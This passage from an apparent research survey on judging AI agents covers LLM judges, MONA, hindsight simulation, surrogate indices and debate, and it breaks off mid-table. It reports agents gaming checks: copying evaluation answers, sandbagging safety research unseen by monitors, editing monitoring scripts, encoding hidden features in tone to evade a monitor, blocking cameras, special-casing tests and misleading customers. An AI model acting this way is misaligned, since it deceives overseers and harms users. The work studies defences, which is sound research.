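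Wahi tried to improve the judge by rewriting its rubric four times, adding stricter definitions, step-by-step checks, and limits on the score for code with these kinds of memory fault. On a set of 54 code directories, the share of scores that exactly matched the reference score fell from 46.3 to 42.6 percent. Having the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after it, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact matches to 51.9 percent and reduced the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

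Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric only gives the judge advice, while changing the order of the judge's output forces it to reason first. That is plausible, but exact matches rose by 5 of 54 directories, or by 3 compared with the original prompt. Also, human experts scored only 15 of the directories, and another model, tuned to agree with them, scored the rest. The evidence that a judge can misunderstand code it has read is stronger in the individual examples than in the averages.

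### What a trajectory shows

An agent's final result may look fine even if the agent reached it in an unacceptable way. In one of Wahi's tests, agents passed all 47 contract-review cases by copying the expected answers from files left over from earlier evaluations. Without access to those files, they passed 68.1 percent. Similarly, some agents in METR's 2025 study found the human developer's solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. To catch this, a judge would need to read the trajectories as well as the answers, because there it could see the agent open the files.

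AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well judges evaluate trajectories. It compares the verdicts of twelve judges with expert labels on about 1,300 runs by web agents, which carry out tasks such as finding a product or filling in a form. No judge had a precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, above about 70 percent. The most precise judge had a recall, or true positive rate, of a little over 80 percent. The hand-written rules that came with the web tasks had a higher precision, about 84 percent, but accepted only about 56 percent of the successful runs. A rule may, for example, reject a correct answer because the agent worded it differently.

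Those judges are now old, but accuracy still seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. In Li's more recent comparison, 2026 judges replaced more trusted labels for web agents than for coding agents. A trajectory may also look like an honest attempt when it isn't one. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

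### Judges that act

A judge that can query the new database could find scrambled postcodes even if the log never printed one. You and colleagues call a judge that makes such checks an agent-as-a-judge and describe its work as a loop:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t), o_t = Ω(a_t), s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), ŷ = g(s_T)

The judge keeps a record of the information it has so far. At each step, it runs a check, such as counting the rows in a table, and adds the result to the record. It continues until it stops and gives a verdict. Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result.

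Their survey distinguishes two kinds of evidence that such a judge can seek. One concerns the state of the world, such as the current contents of files, a database or a live website. The other is outside knowledge that the judge lacks, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judge without this knowledge may also reject a good method simply because it is unfamiliar.

The measured gains are uneven. You et al. compared judges on three standard benchmarks, in which the judge picks the better of two written answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four judges that make extra checks and two that only reason in writing.

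| Judge | Extra checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Adds correctness checks to a preference score | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Checks several aspects separately | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Chooses tools by type of reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Think-RM | None | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
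| RM-R1 | None | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

TIR-Judge did clearly better than the others on RM-Bench, but a judge with no tools came out slightly ahead on JudgeBench. These are small models with different training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the tools. The benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of texts that often leave little to look up, so they barely test whether a judge can find missing evidence, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The table does show that extra checks don't automatically make a judge better, even when they use more resources.

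Checking slows the judge down, because each check takes time and later checks often have to wait for earlier ones. This is a particular problem in training, where a judge may have to grade millions of outputs. The judge may also check the wrong claim or misread a result, then carry the mistake through the rest of its review. The verdict will still come with a list of queries and results, which makes it look well supported.

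If the judge has access to the policy's files and databases, the policy can also use them to influence the judge. A file that the agent wrote could contain instructions addressed to its reviewer. If the agent edited the monitoring script to print "all rows present", a judge that runs the script will accept that output as true. The judge can avoid this by querying the tables directly, but it may not do so. The judge could also cause harm, for example by placing a test order in the live shop. You et al. recommend strict limits on what the judge may do, rules for when it must stop, and a way to pass difficult cases to a person.

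### Which evidence the judge needs

Giving a judge more material helps only if it is the right material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied only what judges were given. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant with three retrieved passages replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price per square foot.

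One study tested three judges on a benchmark that labels whether a source document supports each claim. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5 to 58.7 percent without the source, not far above chance, and 77.5 to 79.5 percent with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but even the best judge without the source did much worse than the weakest judge with it. This is encouraging for weak judges, at least when the verdict depends on comparing two texts.

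When the judge saw only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, it kept 98 percent of the recall it had with the whole source. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

In a test that varied four inputs, the source accounted for all of the improvement in recall, and a statement of the requirements reduced false alarms the most. A correct reference answer helped on questions with a single answer but lowered precision on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable. Giving the judge a reference summary along with the article removed 82 percent of the precision gained from the article, presumably because the judge treated differences from the reference as errors.

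Feedback from a judge without the necessary evidence can be worse than no feedback. In one experiment, a model wrote answers that had to satisfy a list of constraints, then revised them using a judge's comments. The first drafts met 84 percent of the constraints. After comments from a judge that hadn't seen the task, the revised answers met only 70 percent. Comments from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints were nearly as harmful. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the figure from 84 to 87 percent, and giving it an accurate list of its failures raised it to 90 percent.

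These experiments used fairly short texts, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to agents. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues wrote down in advance also failed, although many effects went in the expected direction. A judge can choose the relevant part of a source more easily when it can match a claim in the answer to a passage. If the agent's report never mentions customers' second addresses, a judge that searches the log for the report's claims won't find the line where the script dropped them. If the agent chooses which extracts the judge sees, it may leave out that line as well.

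### Missing evidence and missing understanding

When a judge gets a verdict wrong, a developer can add the relevant observation to the prompt and ask again. If the judge then gives the right verdict, it probably lacked that evidence before. If it repeats the mistake, it either misinterprets the evidence or rates the result by different standards from the developer's.

| Failure | What the judge lacked | What might help |
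|---|---|---|
| It accepts scrambled postcodes that no log entry shows | An observation | Access to the database |
| It misses a conflict with a file outside the change | An observation | Access to the whole project |
| It accepts a plan that ignores German employment rules | Outside knowledge | A legal search or an expert's checklist |
| It reads code that discards errors and calls it defensive | Understanding, or the right values | A more capable judge, better training or a person |

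Tools can supply missing evidence even when the policy is far more capable than the judge. A row-count query returns the same answer whoever wrote the migration script, and a weak judge can compare two numbers. But the judge still has to choose the right check. A load test would have exposed the program that never released memory, but the judge had praised the program and didn't run one. A developer who knows that such faults are common can require the test. This works for familiar faults, but a more capable policy may make mistakes that nobody has listed.

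Some work gives a judge little to check. METR's November 2026 tests included such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation is similar to deciding what to check when judging, so this is some reason to doubt that current models can plan their own checks for unfamiliar work.

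The two kinds of failure can also overlap. A judge with access to the database could look up everything it needs to work out when the shop will run out of order numbers, but it will still approve the migration if it never checks for that limit.

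## Consequences that arrive after the verdict

The order numbers run out fourteen months after the migration, but the judge gives its verdict on the day the agent finishes. A judge's evaluation window is the period it can observe, and the evidence it has, before it must decide. Here the window contains the log, the test results and both databases as they stand that afternoon. No order has failed yet, so even a better judge could not observe that failure, though it might notice a lost row, which is already missing. A developer can rely on the judge to foresee the failure, show the judge a simulation of the coming year, measure something early that predicts late failures, or wait.

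### Rewarding steps by foresight

Outcome supervision rewards an agent for its final result, such as passing tests. Process supervision scores each step, which should discourage the agent from reaching a good result by bad means. But reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximize the sum of its rewards over the whole task, so a step earns credit for every later reward it makes possible, even if the judge gave the step itself a low score.

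Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards for successive steps, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1. Ordinary training values the first step at

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

while MONA values it at

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a language-model judge. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

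Suppose the agent first writes a monitoring script and then runs the migration. A thorough script scores 0.8, including the judge's forecast, but it exposes some lost rows, so the migration scores only 0.6. A lax script scores 0.7, and the migration then scores 1.0. Without discounting, ordinary training favors the lax script because its total is 1.7, against 1.4 for the thorough one. MONA favors the thorough script because it compares only the scripts' own scores. If the judge can't tell the scripts apart and gives both 0.8, ordinary training still favors the lax one, but MONA gives the agent no reason to choose it. MONA is attractive for a weak judge mainly because it stops training from rewarding the trick even when the judge doesn't recognize it.

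Farquhar and colleagues call such tricks multi-step reward hacking. They compared the two methods in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate, better set of tests. The agent trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

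In another environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it 100 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent hid the nationality in its tone, summarizing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and then used the difference to decide. With MONA, the agent scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality. The monitor seems to have made little difference, since the agent still hid the nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

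The last environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and collect the reward for two boxes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the released data that the ordinary neural-network agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs, while the MONA neural-network agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

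MONA limits how well an agent can perform. AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the forecasts are perfect, and that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts assume that expert will take over after each step. Between those cases, the overseer's long-range planning limits the agent's. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because they thought people could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes, but agents have become far more capable since.

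MONA makes no difference in the order-number example. If the overseer doesn't foresee the shortage, the agent gets no reward for choosing a larger integer type, but ordinary training wouldn't reward that choice either unless the training run lasted fourteen months.

Letting the overseer see some results to improve its forecasts can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment by having a frozen copy of the model finish each task and using the outcome as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. They expect similar trouble from a prediction market, where traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why. A forecast protects the developer only if it is about whether the plan is good, rather than what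 score it will get.

The forecasts therefore have to come from a judge that makes mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the forecasts in the grid, the agent often needed to plan several steps ahead to succeed, which also brought it closer to cheating. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned ones. With the best of these, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is little evidence about whether MONA would stay safe with an imperfect judge.

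MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit in a single step. The agent can still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or argue for its plan so persuasively that the judge's forecast is too high.

### Rewarding results by hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) worry mainly that an assistant can inflate people's forecasts of how its advice will turn out. People who rate an assistant right after a conversation are partly making such a forecast, so training on their ratings rewards the assistant for making them optimistic. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

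The main test uses a shopping assistant. A simulated customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which of three products have it. The customer asks questions and then buys something or leaves. With ordinary feedback, the evaluator compares two such conversations immediately, while with hindsight it first learns whether the purchase met the requirement. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the evaluator and simulated the outcomes, and smaller Llama models were trained as the assistant on 10,000 comparisons.

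The researchers defined the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter assistant, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
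| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback pleased its customers but usually misled them, for instance by claiming that televisions without 8K had it. In a study with 200 people, participants who did not yet know how their purchases had turned out rated this assistant 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight feedback 3.69. After they found out, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The study measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product, and 64 percent did so after using the immediate-feedback assistant, compared with 23 percent after using the hindsight one.

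The row for the assistant's own model is encouraging for weak judges. A 7-billion-parameter simulator gets more outcomes wrong than one ten times its size, but it still removed most of the harm. Liang and colleagues explain that a simulator's errors do limited damage if they don't depend on what the assistant said, because the assistant then gains nothing by distorting its answer.

That condition is easy to meet in a shop, where a product table settles whether the television has 8K. It would be much harder to meet for the migration. A simulator of the shop's next year has to start from the agent's script, so the agent could learn to write scripts that simulate well. This is more or less what happened when the frozen model finished the loan decisions, and Farquhar and colleagues cite hindsight feedback as a method whose dangers they want to avoid. The two papers mostly concern different tricks: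 hindsight corrects an overly favorable impression left by a single conversation, while MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick that works later. A developer who uses simulated outcomes to correct false impressions may well bring back delayed tricks in long tasks.

A simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that a simulation of N steps can misstate the difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards per step. Suppose each month is worth between 0 and 1 to the shop and γ is 0.95, so all future months together are worth at most 20. The comparison could be off by as much as 16.3 after three simulated months and 9.3 after fourteen. These are worst cases, and they assume that the simulated months are accurate. A simulator that leaves out order numbers, for example, would show fourteen good months for either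 script.

### Early signs of late effects

Doctors often judge a cancer treatment by whether tumors shrink, because waiting to count deaths can take years. Statisticians call the tumor measurement a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one number:

index(s) = E[Y | S = s]

S stands for the early measurements, Y is the long-run outcome, and the index is the average Y among past cases with the same S. Researchers estimate the index from old data that contain both S and Y. They then run a new experiment, compute the index for each person, and estimate the long-run effect as the average index of people who got the treatment minus the average index of people who didn't.

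The method did well on a job-training program in Riverside, California. Athey and colleagues set aside the program's long-run results, built an index from three other places, and used only the first six quarters of Riverside's data. Their estimates came close to the program's measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than if they had waited for the long-run results.

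The method relies on a fair comparison between the two groups and on two further assumptions. Surrogacy means that once we know the early measurements, knowing the treatment doesn't improve our prediction of the long-run outcome. Comparability means that the same early measurements predict the same outcome in the new data as in the old. We can't test either assumption with the data the method uses, so we have to wait for the long-run outcomes to check them.

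Suppose a developer wants to predict whether a coding agent's patches will still work in a year, and uses the tests as the early measurement. In old data, 90 percent of patches that passed the tests still worked a year later, as did 40 percent of those that failed. The current agent's patches pass 60 percent of the time, so its index is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. A better agent whose patches pass 80 percent of the time gets 0.80. A third agent writes the same patches as the current one, but whenever a patch would fail, it adds code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Only 5 percent of these special-cased patches work in real use.

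| Agent | Patches that pass the tests | Predicted to work after a year | Actually work after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Better | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Special-cases the tests | 100% | 90% | 56% |

The index predicts that the third agent will be 20 points better than the current one, but it is 14 points worse. Surrogacy fails because the agent affects the long-run outcome in ways the test result doesn't capture. A passing patch has a 90 percent chance of lasting if the current agent wrote it and a 56 percent chance if the third agent did. Comparability also fails, because hardly any patches in the old data special-cased the tests.

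Athey and colleagues raise a similar worry about clickbait, which increases clicks on an advertisement without making anyone want the product. They suggest also measuring time spent on the website. For patches, the developer could add tests the agent has never seen. These would expose the special-casing, at least until the agent learned in training to pass them too without fixing the underlying problem.

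Old data, such as the archive of past migrations, can mislead even without cheating, because other causes may affect both the early and late outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such causes make a surrogate index overestimate long-run effects.

Internet companies have a lot of experience with this problem, because they run thousands of experiments a year that last days or weeks but care about results over quarters. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run, and that the short-run value of the target metric is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-run effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating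 the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, found that 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days about 95 percent of the time. But of the changes that the 63-day data clearly favored, the 14-day data identified only 79 percent in one comparison and 65 percent in another.

An index can also be good enough to train on. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways for a company to choose which customers to target, with 18-month revenue as the goal. Choosing customers to maximize revenue in the first months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. With more than a month of data, the index estimated the effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual figures did.

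The reversals that Sigerson and colleagues list are therefore exceptions, but they are the cases most like a judge evaluating a policy in training. For a random group of users, Facebook ranked posts without some of its quality checks, including those against clickbait. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked trashy and tabloid-style videos lower, time spent watching fell by 0.5 percent after three weeks but was higher than in the comparison group after three months. Publishers had an incentive to produce whatever got clicks, much as a policy in training produces whatever the judge rewards. Early proxies seem fairly reliable when nobody is optimizing for them, but reinforcement learning does optimize for them.

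### Waiting for the result

The experts in that workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports one on research ideas. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had preferred the AI's. In the new study, 43 researchers were each given one idea at random. 19 received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, and they spent an average of 103 hours each turning it into experiments and a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores run from 1 to 10.

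| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated for most measures, so the early reviews were a poor guide to individual ideas as well as to the two groups.

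The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before any experiments existed, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simple baseline, cost too much to run, or lacked an obvious comparison. Six AI proposals had also included studies with native speakers or experts, which the people running the experiments replaced with automatic grading to save money. No human proposals were changed in this way, but leaving out the six AI ones didn't change the conclusions.

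These judges were human experts, more capable than the model in most respects. The error therefore came from judging the ideas before they were carried out, not from a capability gap, and a stronger judge reading the same proposals might have made it too. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, which limits how far the result generalizes, and the model is now old. The result is still a warning for anyone who rewards plans by how promising they look, because the model produced ideas that looked better than they were even without being trained against these reviewers.

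For code, the long-run evidence is more reassuring. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code, some written by coding agents and some by people, until the end of 2025. The lines came from 2,794 changes that 215 open-source projects had accepted. When each change had equal weight, programmers modified or deleted agents' lines at a rate 17 percent lower than the rate for human lines in the same project. Some industry reports had suggested instead that programmers soon rewrite what AI tools produce. The lower rate came from assistants that work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot and Codex. Code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, fared about the same as human code over the whole period. When each line had equal weight, a few huge changes dominated the result, and the difference between agents and people was no longer significant.

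When people did change agents' code, they did so for much the same reasons as they changed human code. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the changes to agents' code and 32.5 percent of the changes to human code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) also found little difference in how often code was changed. It followed 508 files by agents and 508 by people for at least six months and counted 1,543 later changes to the agents' files (about 3.0 per file) and 1,695 to the human ones (about 3.3 per file).

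Neither comparison measures quality directly. A line may survive because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Both studies also include only code that the projects kept after whatever review they gave it, and maintainers reject much of what agents write. It is also often unclear whether a person or an agent wrote the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that the two kinds are often interleaved, with no record of which is which. In a sample that Rahman and colleagues checked by hand, the agent had made all the substantive changes in only 67 percent of the contributions credited to it.

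Every line was observed for at least five months. A line that stored order numbers in too small an integer type could have worked for those five months and failed nine months later. Waiting longer makes the answer less useful, because a developer who waits to see how an agent's migrations hold up will learn about an agent that is no longer used. At the rate METR measured, models' time horizons grow about fifteenfold in fourteen months.

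Training a judge on events that have already happened avoids much of the delay. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this for news events in *Future-as-Label*. They showed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only the articles published before a certain date, asked it for the probability of a later event, and had a separate model check later articles for the answer. The reward was log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't, which favors honest probabilities. After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. A version of Qwen seven times its size scored 0.211.

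The researchers work for a company in this business, Lightning Rod Labs, but they have released the data and the model. A developer could do the same with an archive of old migrations and train a judge to predict which ones failed within two years. The judge would learn from failures that earlier agents caused. Those would probably include running out of order numbers, an old and common mistake, but not the new kinds of mistake a more capable agent makes. The news events also resolved within weeks and didn't depend on the model's forecasts, whereas an agent's choices affect the results the judge is predicting.

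### Effects nobody could foresee

An action's consequences keep accumulating over time, and some philosophers think this undermines judging actions by their consequences. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action can change who meets whom and which children are born, and those differences spread through all later history. The effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so Lenman concludes that we have almost no idea which of our actions have the best consequences.

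The usual reply is that we should act on expected value. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would. If either plan's unforeseeable effects are equally likely to be 1,000 better or 1,000 worse than the other's, they cancel in expectation, and making a backup is still the better plan because of its foreseeable advantage of 1.6. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely. He adds that even if it did, the foreseeable reason would be absurdly weak, like choosing between two plans for D-Day because one spares a dog a broken leg. But even a weak reason is enough to decide between two plans if everything else balances.

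Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts this reply for cases where we have no evidence about the distant effects either way. She thinks the harder cases are those where we have some evidence on both sides and no good way to weigh it. Giving money to a charity that saves children's lives also affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Suppose a distant effect is worth either +100 or −100, and the evidence supports any probability of the good result between 40 and 60 percent. Its expected value then lies anywhere between −20 and +20, which can easily outweigh a foreseeable advantage of 1.6. Many decision theorists would insist on picking a single probability and acting on it, but the verdict would then depend on whether they picked 49 or 51 percent, and the evidence doesn't support that much precision.

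Few of a judge's ordinary verdicts are like this. Nobody has a serious argument that a database backup will affect the size of future populations, and anyone who thinks to divide the remaining order numbers by the rate of sales can work out the fourteen months. Greaves's problem is more likely to arise when a judge evaluates national policies or long-term research strategy, where the large effects are distant and disputed. In those cases, a single confident score hides a choice that a person should probably make.

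Judging a choice by its expected value can also give a different answer from judging it by its result. Skipping the backup is a bad choice if the risk of losing the data is 10 percent, but the result is fine nine times out of ten. A judge that compares the result with the safe plan's will prefer skipping the backup in 90 percent of pairs, because a success scores 1 and the safe plan scores 0.5. Training on those preferences could teach the agent to gamble, even though every comparison was accurate. Averaging the scores instead ranks the plans correctly, with −1.1 for skipping the backup and 0.5 for the safe plan, provided the sample includes enough disasters. A developer who uses hindsight should therefore collect scores as well as preferences when rare, large losses are possible.

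Whether the choice was good depends on whose information is used to judge it. The smaller integer type was sensible given what the judge knew, but the agent could have foreseen the shortage, so for the agent the choice was careless. It is fairer to judge the agent by its own information, but a less capable judge may have no way of knowing what the agent could have foreseen.

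## Help for weak judges from critics and debate

A weak judge may fail to identify what an agent could have foreseen, but another strong model would often succeed. A developer could therefore ask a second copy of the agent to look for faults in the first copy's work and report them to the judge. The judge still gives the verdict, so it has to decide which copy is right.

### One faulty script

Suppose the agent's migration script copies customers in pages of 1,000, sorted by surname. After each page, it skips as many customers as it has already copied and takes the next 1,000. This works on a test copy of the database, but on the live one it can miss customers if someone closes an account between pages. For example, suppose the page size is two and the customers are Adams, Brown, Clark and Davis. The script copies Adams and Brown. If Adams then closes her account, the script skips Brown and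 Clark and copies Davis, so it never copies Clark.

A judge working alone sees tidy code and passing tests, and may well accept the script. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer to the judge, with no opponent. The agent might truthfully explain that the loop runs until no customers remain and that the counts matched on the test copy. The judge may be able to ask questions, but it would have to think to ask what happens when someone closes an account during the run.

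In critique, a second model reads the script and gives the judge its opinion once. The example with four customers makes a good objection because even a very weak judge can check it. The judge needs to check it because critics sometimes report faults that don't exist.

Debate lets the two sides answer each other before the judge decides. The agent might reply that the script reads from a snapshot, a frozen view of the database, so closed accounts can't shift the rows. The critic might answer that line 40 opens a new connection for each page, so each page gets its own snapshot. The judge now mainly has to understand line 40 to decide whether the whole script is correct.

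### The argument from complexity theory

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They argued that debate could let a judge settle questions far too large for the judge to check itself. Suppose a claim follows from two smaller claims, each of those from two smaller ones, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has about a million statements, each simple enough for the judge to check.

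One debater, Alice, asserts the main claim and two smaller claims that together imply it. Her opponent, Bob, picks the smaller claim he thinks is false. Alice supports that one with two more claims, Bob picks again, and after 20 rounds the judge checks the last claim Bob picked. If the main claim is false, at least one of the two claims supporting it must be false, and the same holds in every later round, so Bob can always pick a false claim and the judge ends up checking a false one. If the main claim is true, Alice can support it with true claims every round, so the judge checks a true one. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge gets the right answer by checking one of about a million possible statements.

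An opponent also helps with claims that have no short certificate. If the agent wrongly reports that no set of tables exactly fills the maintenance window, an opponent can refute the claim by naming a set that does. In theory, debate between perfect players lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

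Irving says the complexity models start from a huge computation that consults human judgment and would give a safe answer if someone ran all of it. Debate is a way to skip most of the steps, but it doesn't help if the full computation would have given a bad answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that an honest opponent could refute only with an impractical amount of work. Suppose Alice gives a 1,000-step argument that no order can get lost during the switch to the new database, and one step is false. Bob, her honest opponent, may be fairly sure that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge sees a sound step and sides with Alice. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw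 is either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what Bob has to do. Alice, now the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If Bob gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 percent chance of being true, and errors are independent, his estimates imply only a 37 percent chance that all the steps are true. To beat him, Alice has to find a step he has badly misjudged, and she can't do that if she doesn't know where the flaw is.

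This protects an honest Bob, but an honest Alice can lose if her argument is fragile. If Bob raised each estimate from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are true would rise from 37 to 90 percent. So Bob can deny the conclusion of a sound argument with estimates that are each almost right. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, in which small changes to the estimates don't change the conclusion.

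Alice can make an argument more stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim. If nine independent tests are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. If the tests all have the same blind spot, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't verify independence and leave this as an open problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate and had not had the argument checked, argues that a prover could supply correlated evidence that passes any check the judge could run.

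How often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice is unclear. Irving thinks experiments since the original proposal have been too underpowered to detect them.

### Critics that know better than the judge

Early experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. Debate helped, but a debater could win by citing evidence from the story, which is easier than explaining a subtle mistake. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on tasks such as math and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The migration judge is more like the judges in these math and coding tasks,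 because it can read the whole script but may not understand it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal returned to this case with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model proposed a solution, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. An updated post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds math problems.

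They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". A label's F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of solutions deserving that label that it identifies. In one setting, a judge that always accepted the solution would be 60.8 percent accurate but have a macro-F1 of 37.8 percent. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for a judge that saw only the solution, and for judges that also saw a consultant's defense, a single critique or a full debate.

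| Strong model and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
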